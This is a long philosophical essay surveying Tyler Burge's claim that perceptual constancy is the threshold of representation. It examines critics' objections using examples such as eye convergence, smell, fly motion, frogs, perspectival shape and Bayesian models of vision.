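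Burge's substantial claim is that constancy is necessary for perception, and he offers it mainly as an empirical conjecture about the sensory systems that actually exist. Where a system lacks constancies, he expects scientists to be able to explain what it does without mentioning accuracy. He is inclined to go further and say that a capacity without any constancy could not be perceptual, because of what perception is. He bases even this stronger claim on his judgement about what has led scientists to explain some sensory states in terms of accuracy, not on an analysis of the concept of perception. An imaginary sense that had no constancies, but that scientists could explain only by mentioning accuracy, would threaten the stronger claim, but only a real one would refute the conjecture.

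Burge prefers to apply the test to particular capacities rather than whole senses, since even vision has many aspects that are not perceptual. His five steps concern only sensory systems, so the conclusion that all representation begins with perception also requires that no simpler state outside the senses represents anything. His verdict on path integration therefore matters a good deal, because its running total is a stored quantity and not a sensation.

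### The structure of a percept

Burge gives the basic form of a percept as "this F". The "this" is a singular element that works like pointing, picking out the particular thing that caused the percept. The "F" is a general element, which he calls an attributive, and it attributes a property, relation or kind to that thing. The two always occur together, because nobody can see an object without seeing it as having some colour, shape or position, and a percept cannot attribute roundness without attributing it to something.

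A percept can therefore fail in two ways. It may pick out nothing, as when scattered light gives the impression of a solid shape where there is none, or it may pick out a real thing but get its properties wrong, as when a grey target looks white. Burge thinks the second kind of error has a limit, because at least one attribution must be correct for the percept to be of anything. To see a body, for example, the viewer must be looking at a connected whole.

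Different attributives can stand for the same property. For example, seeing a plate's roundness head-on involves a different attributive from seeing it at an angle. Burge uses this point against direct realism, which holds that perception is simply a relation between a perceiver and an object, with no intervening way of representing the object. Blur is one of his examples. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, the blur belongs to the way they see the street, and the street does not itself seem to become blurry. Burge argues that a theory with only a perceiver and a street cannot easily account for this blur.

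Percepts are closer in form to noun phrases than to sentences. In the thought "That body is spherical", "body" helps to pick something out, while "is spherical" describes it without helping to pick it out. In a 2010 lecture for the Institut Jean Nicod, Burge calls this kind of independent predicate the key difference between thought and perception. In a percept, every attributive helps to pick out the particular thing it characterises. Burge also finds no negation, "if" or "all" in perception. An animal can therefore perceive a body as spherical without being able to form a belief.

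### Why the percept belongs to the whole animal

Henry Taylor quotes Burge's definition of perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". The phrase "by the individual" excludes most of what goes on in a visual system. The visual cortex may compare luminance ratios, but the person does not, and has no access to the process or control over it. But when the process ends in a percept of something moving, the person, or the frog, sees something move. Burge complains that some philosophers read vision science as a study of subsystems alone, when much of its purpose is to explain what individuals perceive.

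Burge credits the percept to the whole animal because percepts can guide what the whole animal does. An animal eats, mates, navigates and flees by coordinating its whole body, whereas the narrowing of its pupil in bright light is something that happens in its eye. Burge calls such whole-body behaviour primitive agency. It does not require representation, since very simple organisms also feed and move about. But once an animal can perceive, its percepts can guide this behaviour by presenting it with goals, obstacles and threats.

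Agency also helps to determine what percepts are about. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge points out that animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them represented anything, and that biologists explain those activities in terms of ordinary physical things and properties. When representation appeared, these were the natural candidates for what percepts represent, rather than patterns on the retina or "undetached rabbit parts", Quine's phrase for the parts that are present wherever a rabbit is. Burge admits that this excludes only broad categories. To settle whether a particular animal represents size or shape, scientists have to find out what it can discriminate and which constancies it has.

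Some of Burge's other conditions on perceivers are more demanding. Coliva reports that Burge thinks perception always involves representing time, though it need not involve representing spatial relations. Part of his reason is that perception requires a fairly sophisticated kind of memory. Gross's *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation* argues that this reasoning fails. If Gross is right, a perceiver could be simpler than Burge supposes, but it would still need constancies.

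### Individual Representationalism

Burge thinks deflationists put the threshold of representation too low, but much of *Origins of Objectivity* is about philosophers who put it too high. He calls their view Individual Representationalism. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* summarises it as the view that individuals can represent the world objectively only if they themselves represent the conditions that make this possible. Burge argues that for Strawson and Gareth Evans, those conditions included a general framework of space and a distinction between how things seem and how they are. Quine required a language with devices for identity, plurals and quantity, and Davidson required a concept of objectivity, which he linked to having beliefs about beliefs and to communicating with others. Burge objects that psychologists successfully study perception in animals and infants that meet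 none of these demands. He grants that a perceiver's psychology must separate the environment from the perceiver's own stimulation, but holds that formation principles can do this without the perceiver representing the separation. His criticism is strongest against these philosophers' claims about perception. They were often more interested in how people think and talk about objects, and Burge's argument does not show that thought and language are possible without the abilities they described.

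### Whether the explanatory need is real

Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, objects that Burge stipulates instead of arguing. *Origins of Objectivity* finds "no explanatory need" for accuracy conditions in feelings of heat or pain, but according to Schwarz it never considers an explanatory project that might use them. Suppose someone moves a hand from iced water to lukewarm water, which feels hot, and so believes it is hot. A natural explanation is that the sense of temperature misrepresented the water's temperature. Schwarz asks how such sensations could systematically affect beliefs if they had no content. He adds that biologists do attribute content to the visual states of bees, and that Burge corrects them without asking why they do so. He also complains that the book ignores Bayesian models of perception, which he says use a notion of content that goes beyond correlation but does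 not depend on constancies.

Burge's best reply comes from his account of method. Representational content, he says in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, "earns its place in science through its role in successful scientific explanation". By that standard, anyone who wants to add accuracy to an explanation has to show what the addition explains. Burge goes through the explanations of beaconing and path integration and sets out what they contain, so he does not merely stipulate that the two lack content. He could treat the lukewarm water in the same way. Cooling has changed how the skin's receptors respond, the sensation follows from their response, and the error is in the belief that the person forms. This account is coherent, but the reply works less well for temperature than for beaconing, because it assumes that psychologists lose nothing by leaving error out of the sensation, which is what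 Schwarz wants Burge to prove.

Schwarz also argues that Burge gives percepts too small a role in explaining behaviour. Percepts ordinarily help to explain behaviour in combination with goals and some record of the surroundings. Burge reserves belief for creatures capable of propositional thought, and according to Schwarz, Burge's book does not discuss desires. Yet a hunting spider that has lost sight of its prey still seems to represent where the prey is. *Origins of Perception* offers a partial answer, since it allows for perceptual memory, perceptual anticipation and capacities that combine several senses without amounting to reason.

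Burge develops this side of his theory in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), which examines how perception relates to attention, memory, anticipation, emotion, learning, imagination and conation, the family of goal-directed states that includes wants. The contents list includes a chapter on conation at the level of perception and the simple actions that perception guides. This partly supplies the companion states that Schwarz found missing, but it does not affect the argument about temperature.

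The 2022 book still treats perception as the most primitive kind of representational mind, and one of its chapter titles calls constancy "A Central Psychological Natural Kind". Burge adds a formal semantics for percepts, which sets out how their singular and general elements determine when they are accurate. He also explains how that structure fits into an iconic format, one that resembles a picture or map more than a sentence. In *Perception: Ground of Empirical Objectivity*, he still distinguishes perceiving from sensing, and perceptual representation from the kind that information theory can explain.

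In *Perception: Where Mind Begins* (2014), Burge names two marks of mind, consciousness and representation, and focuses on representation. He thinks each can occur without the other. Some animals may feel pain, and so be conscious, while representing nothing. Conversely, people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Burge cites evidence that their vision has constancies, and concludes that they perceive those things without being conscious of them.

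## Is constancy necessary and sufficient for representation?

Burge conjectures that constancy is necessary for perception, so a single sense that perceives without constancies would refute the conjecture. Sufficiency is harder to attack, because he defines a perceptual constancy as a capacity to represent something. Critics have instead asked whether mechanisms that psychologists ordinarily call constancies need accuracy conditions.

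### Distance from the convergence of the eyes

When someone looks at a nearby object, their eyes turn inwards until the two lines of sight meet at it. For an object straight ahead, the distance to the meeting point is

D = I / (2 tan(γ/2))

where I is the distance between the eyes and γ is the angle between the lines of sight. If the eyes are 6.3 cm apart, an angle of 7.2° puts the meeting point at 50 cm and an angle of 3.6° puts it at 1 m. The method is much less useful further away, since the angle falls only from 0.6° to 0.3° between 6 m and 12 m. Ganson and colleagues put its limit at about 6 m.

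Burge treats seeing distance in this way as one of the simplest perceptual capacities. Ganson and colleagues agree that it is as good an example of perception as any, but argue that it involves neither an underdetermination problem nor a constancy. The formula for size has two unknowns, but the formula for distance has only one, D, because the distance between a person's eyes is fixed and signals from the eye muscles supply the angle. D then follows by geometry, so there is nothing for a formation principle to add.

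Burge answers that the geometry does not determine whether anything is at the meeting point. Ganson and colleagues reply that the calculation concerns only the distance to that point. But people see objects at distances, not intersections of lines. If someone looking at wallpaper with a repeating pattern turns their eyes too far inwards, each eye can fix on a different copy of the motif, and the wallpaper then seems to float in front of the wall. The calculation locates the meeting point correctly, but the person sees the wallpaper in the wrong place. The visual system normally gets the distance right because both eyes are usually looking at the same thing, and its reliance on this looks like a modest formation principle.

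Burge has more trouble showing that a constancy is involved. He proposes a "distance constancy", the capacity to see something at a given distance whatever kind of thing it is. A red circle, a blue square and a rough black body in motion stimulate the eyes very differently, yet convergence can make all three look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues accept that perceived distance is stable in this way, but deny that psychologists would call it a constancy. A grey sheet of paper looks just as light after someone cuts it into a new shape, but nobody counts that as lightness constancy. Lightness constancy interests psychologists because luminance mixes reflectance with illumination, and the visual system has to separate them. Ganson and colleagues find no such mixture in the stimulus for distance.

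The traditional definition of constancy also causes difficulty. *Reconsidering perceptual constancy* states it as a capacity to perceive properties that do not depend on the perceiver or the context. An object's distance from the viewer depends on where the viewer is, so perceiving that distance would not count as a constancy.

Burge therefore faces a dilemma. If he uses "constancy" in the psychologists' sense, seeing distance by convergence is perception without constancy. If he counts any stability under changing stimulation, then a drinker who can still taste the juniper in slightly diluted gin has a constancy, and so does someone whose pain still burns when its intensity varies slightly. Burge could reply that only the drinker's judgement is stable, not the taste, but Ganson and colleagues point out that similar stability is easy to find in creatures that cannot make judgements.

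A better reply is that a perceptual constancy holds across large changes in proximal stimulation, and the gin and pain examples involve only slight ones. Burge could also point out that human convergence belongs to a visual system with many constancies, and that size constancy uses registered distance. That would protect his claim about whole senses, but he prefers to apply the test to particular capacities. The example also works only if convergence contributes to perceived distance, which a few psychologists doubt.

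### Smell

According to Ganson and colleagues, Burge classes human smell as sensory registration. Its function is to register chemicals in the air at the nostrils, and he finds no constancies or underdetermination problem in it. He takes a similar view of much of taste.

Some evidence suggests that smell is also stable across large changes in concentration. In 2009, Kenta Asahina and colleagues reported that fruit-fly larvae crawl towards ethyl butyrate, a fruity-smelling chemical, across a 500-fold range of concentrations. The larvae have three types of receptor neuron that respond to it at different thresholds, and larvae with only one type working were attracted over a narrower range. Burge could call this mere tolerance, because approaching both a strong and a weak source does not show that a larva identifies them as the same odour.

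A 1978 human experiment is harder to dismiss. Robert Teghtsoonian and colleagues had people sniff odours gently or vigorously. A vigorous sniff draws more of the odorant past the receptors each second, but the odours seemed about equally strong either way. The researchers called this an olfactory analogue of size constancy. It also resembles lightness constancy, because the stimulus depends on both the odour's concentration and the force of the sniff, but people's judgements mainly reflect the concentration.

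If smell has constancies, Burge can keep his conjecture and has to change only his classification of smell. He bases that classification partly on a lack of evidence for such constancies, and Cohen notes that researchers have studied constancy far more in vision than in the other senses.

### Direction constancy in the fly

A fruit fly tends to turn with its surroundings, so if the whole scene drifts to the left, the fly turns left. But turning left makes the scene slide to the right across its eyes. If it responded to that motion too, it would turn back again and get nowhere. The fly has to distinguish motion in the scene from motion that it causes itself:

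image motion = scene motion − fly's own turn

If leftward motion is positive, a fly turning left at 50° per second in a still scene receives an image motion of −50. It would receive the same −50 if it stayed still while the scene turned to the right, so it can't tell the two cases apart from the image alone. If the fly's visual system also receives a copy of the motor command, it can add 50 to −50 and get 0, and the fly does not respond.

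In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted a hoverfly's head through 180° on its neck, which reversed the sign of the image motion. A left turn of 50° per second now produced an image motion of +50. Adding the motor copy gave 100, as if the scene were rushing to the left, so the fly turned further left and went round in circles.

Ganson and colleagues offer direction constancy as an example of a constancy without formation principles. The fly has all the data it needs and only has to combine them. Burge says that similar cases involve computation without representation, which seems to commit him to saying that some direction constancies are not genuine. Ganson and colleagues think he makes this exception only to save his theory.

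The hoverfly gives Burge some support. The change of sign in one signal explains why the fly circled, and it is not clear what we would gain by adding that the fly was wrong about the scene. But convergence also combines an eye signal with a signal from the body to find one unknown, and Burge regards it as perception. He can best separate the two by saying that convergence contributes to seeing a particular thing at a particular place, whereas the fly's calculation only removes an unwanted part of a signal. That distinction depends on what the rest of the visual system does, not on whether the calculation has to go beyond its data.

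### Inflexible behaviour

Ganson and colleagues also argue that a state produced by a constancy may have content that explains nothing. They take the idea from Dretske, who asks whether a state affects behaviour because of what it means. Suppose an opera singer belts out "coffee please" in a café. The sound shatters a glass, and the waiter brings coffee because of what the words mean.

The test is whether behaviour would change if a state came to indicate something else. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards suitable temperatures, and would respond to its sensory states in the same way even if a change in its surroundings altered what they indicated. A rat that has learned to follow white walls to food would stop following them if they no longer led to food. Many instinctive behaviours, like the bacterium's, would not change, even when a constancy triggers them.

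Frogs may have constancy without representation. Researchers once thought that a frog snapped at any small dark spot moving across its retina. Later experiments, which Adams and Maher describe, showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot cast by a large, distant object and snap at a large spot cast by a small, near one. If this snapping is completely inflexible, the frog would continue to snap even if every small moving thing became poisonous. By Dretske's test, the content of its visual state would then not help explain the snap.

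Burge can accept this and still say that the content explains why images of such different sizes lead to the same response. His theory requires accuracy conditions to play a part in some successful explanation, but not necessarily an explanation of behaviour. Ganson and colleagues grant that constancies help to explain how an animal can discriminate more than its stimulation alone would allow. The rat is also a doubtful model for the origin of representation, because it already had to see which walls were white in order to learn what white walls were a sign of. Burge similarly objects to Dretske that theories of this kind of learning presuppose representation.

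### Distal properties and reality

Adams and Maher challenge a different step. Burge says that constancies separate what is in the environment from what is local to the perceiver. Adams and Maher take him to reason that this is like distinguishing reality from appearance, and that a state that does so can be accurate or inaccurate. They reply that a plate's retinal image is just as real as the plate. To be a mere appearance, the image would have to present the world as being some way, but Burge himself holds that retinal images represent nothing.

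According to Adams and Maher, the possibility of error does not distinguish constancies either. A mammal's shivering has the function of indicating that its body is too cold, but it can occur when the body is not. They see no reason why a state that indicates something outside the body should have accuracy conditions if one that indicates something inside it does not.

One possibility is that perception represents a property only if the proximal stimulus varies while the property stays the same. A cube's outline changes as a viewer walks around it, but a sphere's outline is always round. On this view, people would represent the shape of cubes but not of spheres, which would be odd.

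The sphere example is a weak objection to Burge, because only the shape of the sphere's outline stays the same in its image. The image grows as the sphere gets closer, and its shading changes with the light. A flat disc seen face-on has the same outline, so the visual system still has to solve an underdetermination problem. Burge also defines constancy as a capacity, and people see a sphere's shape with the same capacity they use for cubes and tilted plates. The objection about appearance and reality is more serious. Burge can avoid it by giving up the comparison, but then the case for accuracy conditions rests entirely on what vision science needs in its explanations.

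### Under-constancy and self-correction

When psychologists measure constancy, the result usually falls between the proximal and distal values, which they call under-constancy. Adams and Maher infer that frogs do not respond only to the real size of objects, because the size of the retinal image also affects the response. *Stability by Degrees* concludes more broadly, from the history of psychology, that what people perceive differs systematically from the distal facts and is stable only to a degree.

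It is unclear what an intermediate percept represents. If a disc with a reflectance of 0.40 looks like one of 0.30, the percept could misrepresent reflectance or correctly indicate some mixture of reflectance and illumination. Burge needs the first description to be right. Under-constancy is compatible with it, since a capacity can represent a property imperfectly, but the measurements alone do not establish it.

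Adams and Maher allow that representations can be inaccurate, but they object that a constancy mechanism can do nothing about its errors. If Nat says that the window should be shut, the window falls short of a standard but cannot shut itself, whereas if Nat tells himself that he should shut his mouth, he can correct the fault. Adams and Maher hold that a state is inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can respond to its own inaccuracies, though the system need not always correct or even notice them. They suggest that vervet monkeys may qualify, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for giving false alarm calls.

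The requirement that a system respond to its own errors has two weaknesses. The first is that some of the processes behind perception do change in response to error. People normally see shaded bumps and hollows as if light came from above, and in 2004 Wendy Adams and colleagues found that letting people touch the shapes could shift this assumption. Zed Adams and Maher could reply that touch and vision together form a larger system, where they expect to find representation. But then many animals would qualify without social training. The requirement may also be too easy for machines to meet. A thermostat that checked its metal strip against a second thermometer, and adjusted the strip when the two disagreed, would respond to its own errors.

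Burge, by contrast, holds in *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014) that functions such as eating have natural standards of functioning well, which apply to animals before they represent anything. A heart that stops pumping is failing even though it cannot restart itself. If standards of function do not require self-correction, Adams and Maher need a further argument that standards of accuracy do.

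### Rival accounts of constancy

Much of this dispute depends on what a constancy is. In *The nature of perceptual constancies*, Schulte (2021) argues that the dispute cannot be settled without answering that question, and that the standard definitions are inadequate. He instead builds a general account from standard examples. Burge's own definition cannot settle the dispute because it already contains the word "represent".

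Cohen offers no definition of constancy and doubts that a single process produces it. People show colour constancy for unfamiliar objects, and so do goldfish, honeybees and young infants, which suggests that it does not depend on memory or thought. Yet knowing a fruit's usual colour improves constancy. Cohen concludes that even lightness constancy results from several mechanisms, some more cognitive than others. This challenges Burge's view that constancy is a natural psychological kind, although different mechanisms can serve a single capacity.

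Cohen also describes models of colour constancy that, like Foster and Nascimento's, compare signals without working out any surface's colour. Such a system could treat two patches as the same colour without attributing a particular colour to either. It might still count as representing sameness, but it would lack the kind of percept Burge describes, which attributes a property to a particular thing.

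Burge holds that seeing a plate's roundness from different angles involves different ways of presenting the same shape. Rescorla (2014), in *Perceptual Constancies and Perceptual Modes of Presentation*, praises Burge's book but criticises this view. One could instead say that the percepts present the roundness in the same way and differ only in the slant they attribute to the plate. Giving up Burge's view would change his theory of what percepts are made of, but constancy could still be the threshold of representation.

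### Perspectival shape

The dispute over tilted coins bears on whether constancy is necessary. If people perceive the ellipse that a tilted coin projects, as well as its roundness, they perceive something that changes whenever they move. Perception would then represent a shape that the constancies are supposed to correct for. Burge and Burge avoid this result by saying that people sense the ellipse without perceiving it.

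In experiments by Morales, Bax and Firestone, subjects took longer to find an elliptical coin when the circular coin beside it was turned to project a matching ellipse than when the circular coin faced them. The slowdown appeared in all nine original experiments and in a tenth published in 2021. In Morales and Cohen's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Morales compares the task to looking for a red book, which takes longer among orange books than among green ones.

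| Experiment with real coins | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Circle facing the subject | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Circle turned in depth | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Burge and Burge argue that the turned coin's true shape was harder to make out. Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, regard this as their critics' best argument. They reply that the effect persisted when subjects had to look for a full second before answering, and when real coins stayed in view for nearly half an hour, after every subject had identified all the shapes correctly without time pressure. They add that subjects would also be expected to make more errors if the two coins looked alike. Since both explanations predict more errors, we can't tell from accuracy alone which is right. The results with the delay and the real coins make it less likely that subjects just needed more time to work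 out the shapes, though Morales and Firestone do not claim to have settled the matter.

Morales and Firestone also point out that Burge and Burge accept that people are commonly aware of the ellipse. They still disagree about whether this awareness is perceptual. *Perspectival shapes are viewpoint-dependent relational properties* (2024) argues that the ellipse is a relational property that depends on how the coin is placed relative to the viewer. That would make it similar to slant, which Burge and Burge count as distal, so they would need another reason to deny that people perceive it.

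In his symposium commentary, Cohen is more cautious about the experiments. He accepts that people represent the projected shape somewhere in their psychology, but notes that response times cannot show whether the delay arises in perception or later, or whether the representation is conscious.

Henke and Weksler (2023), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, describe one way perspectival shape could affect visual search unconsciously. Before people examine objects one by one, their visual system quickly screens the scene for likely targets. If it screens by outline when the target is an oval coin, it can rule out a circular coin that faces the viewer but not one that is turned, so the subject has to check both coins. This would slow the search even if the turned coin looked perfectly round. Burge could accept this explanation, because screening by outline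 only requires the visual system to match one registered pattern against another.

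## Does vision science need states that can be accurate or inaccurate?

Burge's argument depends on the premise that vision scientists cannot explain what people see without mentioning states that are accurate or inaccurate. If they can, the science doesn't need the distinction his threshold marks, however constancy works. Bayesian models are useful for examining this premise because they are among the most exact theories of how the visual system arrives at one interpretation of a scene when the stimulation is consistent with many.

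### Bayesian models of vision

A Bayesian model weighs possible scenes against one another, using a rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes:

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

The prior, p(scene), is the probability of the scene before the image arrives. The likelihood, p(image | scene), is how probable the image would be if the scene were real. Multiplying the two for each scene and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, p(scene | image).

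A picture of a grey disc that is brighter at the top could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose bumps and dents are equally common, light comes from above with probability 0.9, and a scene either fits the image (likelihood 1) or does not (likelihood 0).

| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, lit from above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
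| Bump, lit from below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, lit from above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, lit from below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The posterior for a bump is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The image fits a bump and a dent equally well, so the preference for a bump comes entirely from the prior about light. Turning the picture over puts the bright edge at the bottom. The image then fits either a bump lit from below, with a product of 0.05, or a dent lit from above, with a product of 0.45, so the posterior for a dent is 0.9. People also switch from seeing a bump to seeing a dent when the picture is turned over.

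The model also needs a rule for turning these probabilities into a single percept. Many models use the estimate with the highest expected benefit. Others sample an estimate at random from the posterior, so this disc would look like a bump nine times in ten.

Bayesian models can also explain errors that at first seem unrelated to ambiguity. Low-contrast patterns seem to move more slowly than high-contrast ones, and in 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues explained this with a prior that favours slow speeds. In a simplified version, where the prior is a normal curve centred on zero and the measurement error is also normal,

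estimated speed = measured speed × σ_prior² / (σ_prior² + σ_measurement²)

Each σ is the spread of the corresponding curve. Suppose the prior's spread and the measured speed are both 10° per second. If the measurement has a spread of 5° per second at high contrast, the estimate is 10 × 100/125 = 8° per second. If low contrast raises that spread to 10° per second, the estimate falls to 5° per second, although the measured speed is the same. The full model accounts for several other motion illusions with the same prior.

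### Retraining the assumption about light

If vision relies on an assumption about where light comes from, experience might be able to change it. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, had people look with one eye at shaded discs in various orientations and say whether each was a bump or a dent. The answers showed the light direction each person's visual system assumed, which was roughly overhead. During training, people could also touch the discs through a device that simulated their shape. The shapes they felt were those the discs would have had if the light had come from 30° to one side of the person's assumed direction. When people then judged the discs by sight alone, their assumed light direction had shifted towards the trained one.

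Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, fitted a simple Bayesian model to results of this kind. If the spread of its prior is set to match the 9-to-1 odds in the table, the model reduces to

odds of seeing a bump = 9^(cos d)

where d is the angle between the disc's bright edge and the assumed light direction. For someone who assumes light from directly overhead, a disc with its bright edge on the right has d = 90°, so the odds are even. Moving the assumed light 30° to the right reduces d to 60° and raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A disc that is bright at the top barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.87. Retraining therefore shows up most clearly in discs lit from the side.

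Adams and colleagues also asked people to judge how light or dark a version of the Mach card looked, a figure that resembles a folded sheet. These judgements changed too, although people had not been trained on the card. If touch had only taught them that discs with certain shading were bumps, their judgements of the card would have had no obvious reason to change. A new assumption about light explains both results.

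However, the whole visual system may not share a single assumption about light direction. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that similar training shifted the assumed light direction when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for a target among shaded objects. In the 2010 study, the effects lasted for days even though people had returned to ordinary lighting. Adams and colleagues suggest that people continued to assume the new light direction in the laboratory and their old one everywhere else.

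The 2010 study also tested what makes people relearn. One group touched the objects while looking with one eye, as before. A second group touched them but also had binocular disparity, which showed the true simulated shape from the start, and learned much less. A third group touched nothing and saw the disparity only intermittently, at the moments when someone else had touched each object. This group learned as much as the first. Adams and colleagues conclude that vision recalibrates fastest when new evidence overturns an existing percept, which they call the "oops" factor.

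Disagreement between successive percepts drove the learning. This looks like a system responding to its own errors, but the objects were computer simulations, so strictly there was no real bump or dent to get wrong. Even so, the disagreement is hard to describe without content. A percept of a bump conflicts with a later percept of a dent because both concern the shape of the same object. A critic could speak of mismatched signals instead, but would have to explain why only some mismatches cause rapid learning, since shading and disparity also gave mismatched signals to the group that learned little.

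### What a prior is about

Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, argues that accuracy is involved both in what these explanations explain and in the states they use to explain it. An illusion is an inaccurate percept, so anyone who tries to explain illusions assumes that percepts can be accurate or inaccurate. The states that explain them must also be about something. For example, a prior makes faint patterns look slow because it assigns higher probabilities to slow speeds than to fast ones.

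The mathematics alone does not establish that the prior is about speed. A modeller describes the prior with a curve over numbers, and the same curve could describe a prior about size or distance. The same prior also needs different curves for metres per second and feet per second, yet nobody supposes that the visual system uses either unit. Rescorla concludes that the range of speeds a psychological state represents identifies that state, and that the curve is only the modeller's way of describing it.

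This argument works only if the states are real. The philosopher Ned Block doubts that they are, because natural selection could produce a system that behaves as if it followed Bayes' rule without representing any probabilities. His example is an experiment in which researchers divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, which was steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the variable pot when they were scarce. Although pea plants have no nervous system with which to weigh risks, they did what an agent weighing risks should do according to decision theory.

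Rescorla agrees that the plant represents nothing but denies that the cases are alike. Nobody has built a Bayesian model of root growth that specifies a prior, predicts measurements and unifies several findings, whereas models of motion perception do all three. He also appeals to retraining. If the visual system has a prior about light, it makes sense that evidence of a new light direction shifts its responses toward that direction. If the system merely behaves as though it had one, its responses might have changed in some other way or not at all.

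Block replies that a system able to imitate a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla answers that this is only a possibility until someone turns it into a model that explains the data equally well. The answer is fair, but a future model could undermine his case. Saha and colleagues' networks reproduced many lightness illusions from edges alone, without explicit assumptions about light, although their study did not address the effects of touch.

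Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish two uses of Bayesian models that can be confused in this dispute. Some researchers use the models only to describe how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, while others make claims about the neural mechanisms in between. A model that describes the outputs well is not automatically evidence about the mechanisms. Rescorla's position depends on claims about mechanisms, and the retraining results are better evidence for those claims than a good fit to people's judgements is.

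Even if Rescorla is right, his argument does not support constancy as the threshold. On his definition, a state represents if it has properties that contribute to conditions for being accurate, true or fulfilled. He applies this definition to estimates of where a person's own hand is, and to navigation. In one study he discusses, people steering towards a remembered place by visual motion tended to overshoot it. A prior for slow speeds explains this, because it makes people underestimate their speed and therefore how far they have travelled. Burge could accept that example, since vision supplies the information about speed. But if a Bayesian model explained an animal's errors in path integration from muscular effort, Rescorla's reasoning would apply equally to that case, in which Burge finds no representation of distance.

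Rescorla also attributes more representation to the visual system than Burge does. For Burge, the tendency to interpret shading as if light came from above is a formation principle, which the system follows without representing it. Rescorla treats the light-from-above prior as a state that assigns probabilities to directions of light, and so represents those directions. The Bayesian defence therefore supports Burge's claim that psychology needs accuracy conditions, but not his account of where they begin.

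### Invariants and sensorimotor skill

The psychologist James Gibson rejected the assumption behind Bayesian models that stimulation is ambiguous. He argued that it seems ambiguous only because psychologists think of it as a still image on one retina. People move through a structured environment, and the light that reaches them contains invariants, which are patterns that stay the same during this movement and correspond to properties of the environment.

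On level ground, the horizon is at the height of the viewer's eyes, so it crosses any taller object at that height. If the viewer's eyes are 1.6 m above the ground and the horizon crosses a tree halfway up, the tree is 3.2 m tall. This holds whether the tree is 10 m or 100 m away, so the viewer does not have to estimate the distance. Cone-excitation ratios play a similar role for colour. Gibson thought that perceivers simply pick up such invariants, with no need for an inner estimate that might be right or wrong.

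This is a serious alternative for well-lit scenes full of detail, where a constancy might just be sensitivity to the right pattern. It has trouble with cases where no available pattern specifies the shape. The shaded disc fits a bump and a dent equally well, yet people see one or the other. After training, the same disc can look different although the light reaching the eye has not changed. A Gibsonian can reply that staring at a picture with one eye is a poor guide to ordinary vision, and that training teaches people to respond to a different feature of the light. Neither reply explains why people see a definite shape when the light doesn't specify one. Without accuracy conditions, Gibson's theory cannot explain why people make the particular errors they do.

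In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave movement an even larger part. They proposed that seeing is the use of a practical grasp of how stimulation changes with movement. The image of a tilted round plate is an ellipse that widens as the viewer leans over it and becomes a circle when the viewer is directly above. Plates at different slants produce different ellipses but obey the same rule of change. On this view, shape constancy is mastery of that rule, and the brain does not need to build a model of the plate.

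Suppose that the plate is really elliptical and that someone who has not yet moved sees it as round. According to the theory, this person is prepared for the image to widen into a circle when they lean over, but it doesn't. If their preparation was mistaken, the theory has accuracy conditions after all, though they concern future stimulation rather than the plate. If the preparation could not be mistaken, it is unclear what made the plate look round before the person moved, and the theory loses its explanation of illusions in motionless viewers.

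### Regularities and covariation without content

In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi accepts that percepts represent but denies that the other parts of a Bayesian model represent anything. Light usually comes from above, and evolution and experience may have shaped the visual system to turn shading into perceived shape accordingly. The system is then suited to overhead light without having any state that stands for it. Similarly, a coat can suit a cold climate without anyone reading information about the weather from it.

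Burge can agree with nearly all of this, given his view of formation principles. If the percept has accuracy conditions but the prior does not, psychologists can still explain why people wrongly see a dent as a bump, but they lose Rescorla's explanation of why retraining has the effects it does. Orlandi could say that touch adjusts a bias in the processing shared by shape and lightness perception. That is possible, but without a detailed model of the bias, it doesn't explain the shift as well as a changed assumption about light does.

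The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, go further and deny that basic perception has any content. They argue that covariation is everywhere in nature and does not by itself set a standard of correctness. A state in a frog's brain may occur when small moving things are nearby, and the frog may have survived because of this, but neither fact makes the state represent that something is there. They do accept that people who use language and other shared symbols have mental states with content.

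Hutto and Myin's best evidence comes from research on frogs and toads, which Burge counts as perceivers because they have constancies. *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (Springle 2019) reports a survey of that research by the philosopher Karen Neander. Neander favours attributing content to such animals, but she concedes that the scientists seldom say what a frog's neural response means and rarely describe it as an error. They more often ask whether the animal's behaviour is appropriate. Hutto and Myin infer that the science would still hold if frogs responded to features of their surroundings without representing them.

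Burge does not take a psychologist's use of the word "representation" as proof of representation, and by the same reasoning, the word's absence does not prove that nothing represents. Still, if researchers can explain how a frog distinguishes a near fly from a distant cow by tracing its neural circuits and their evolution, it is hard to say what would go unexplained without representational content. This is awkward for Burge, since the frog's constancies are supposed to create the need for explanations that appeal to such content.

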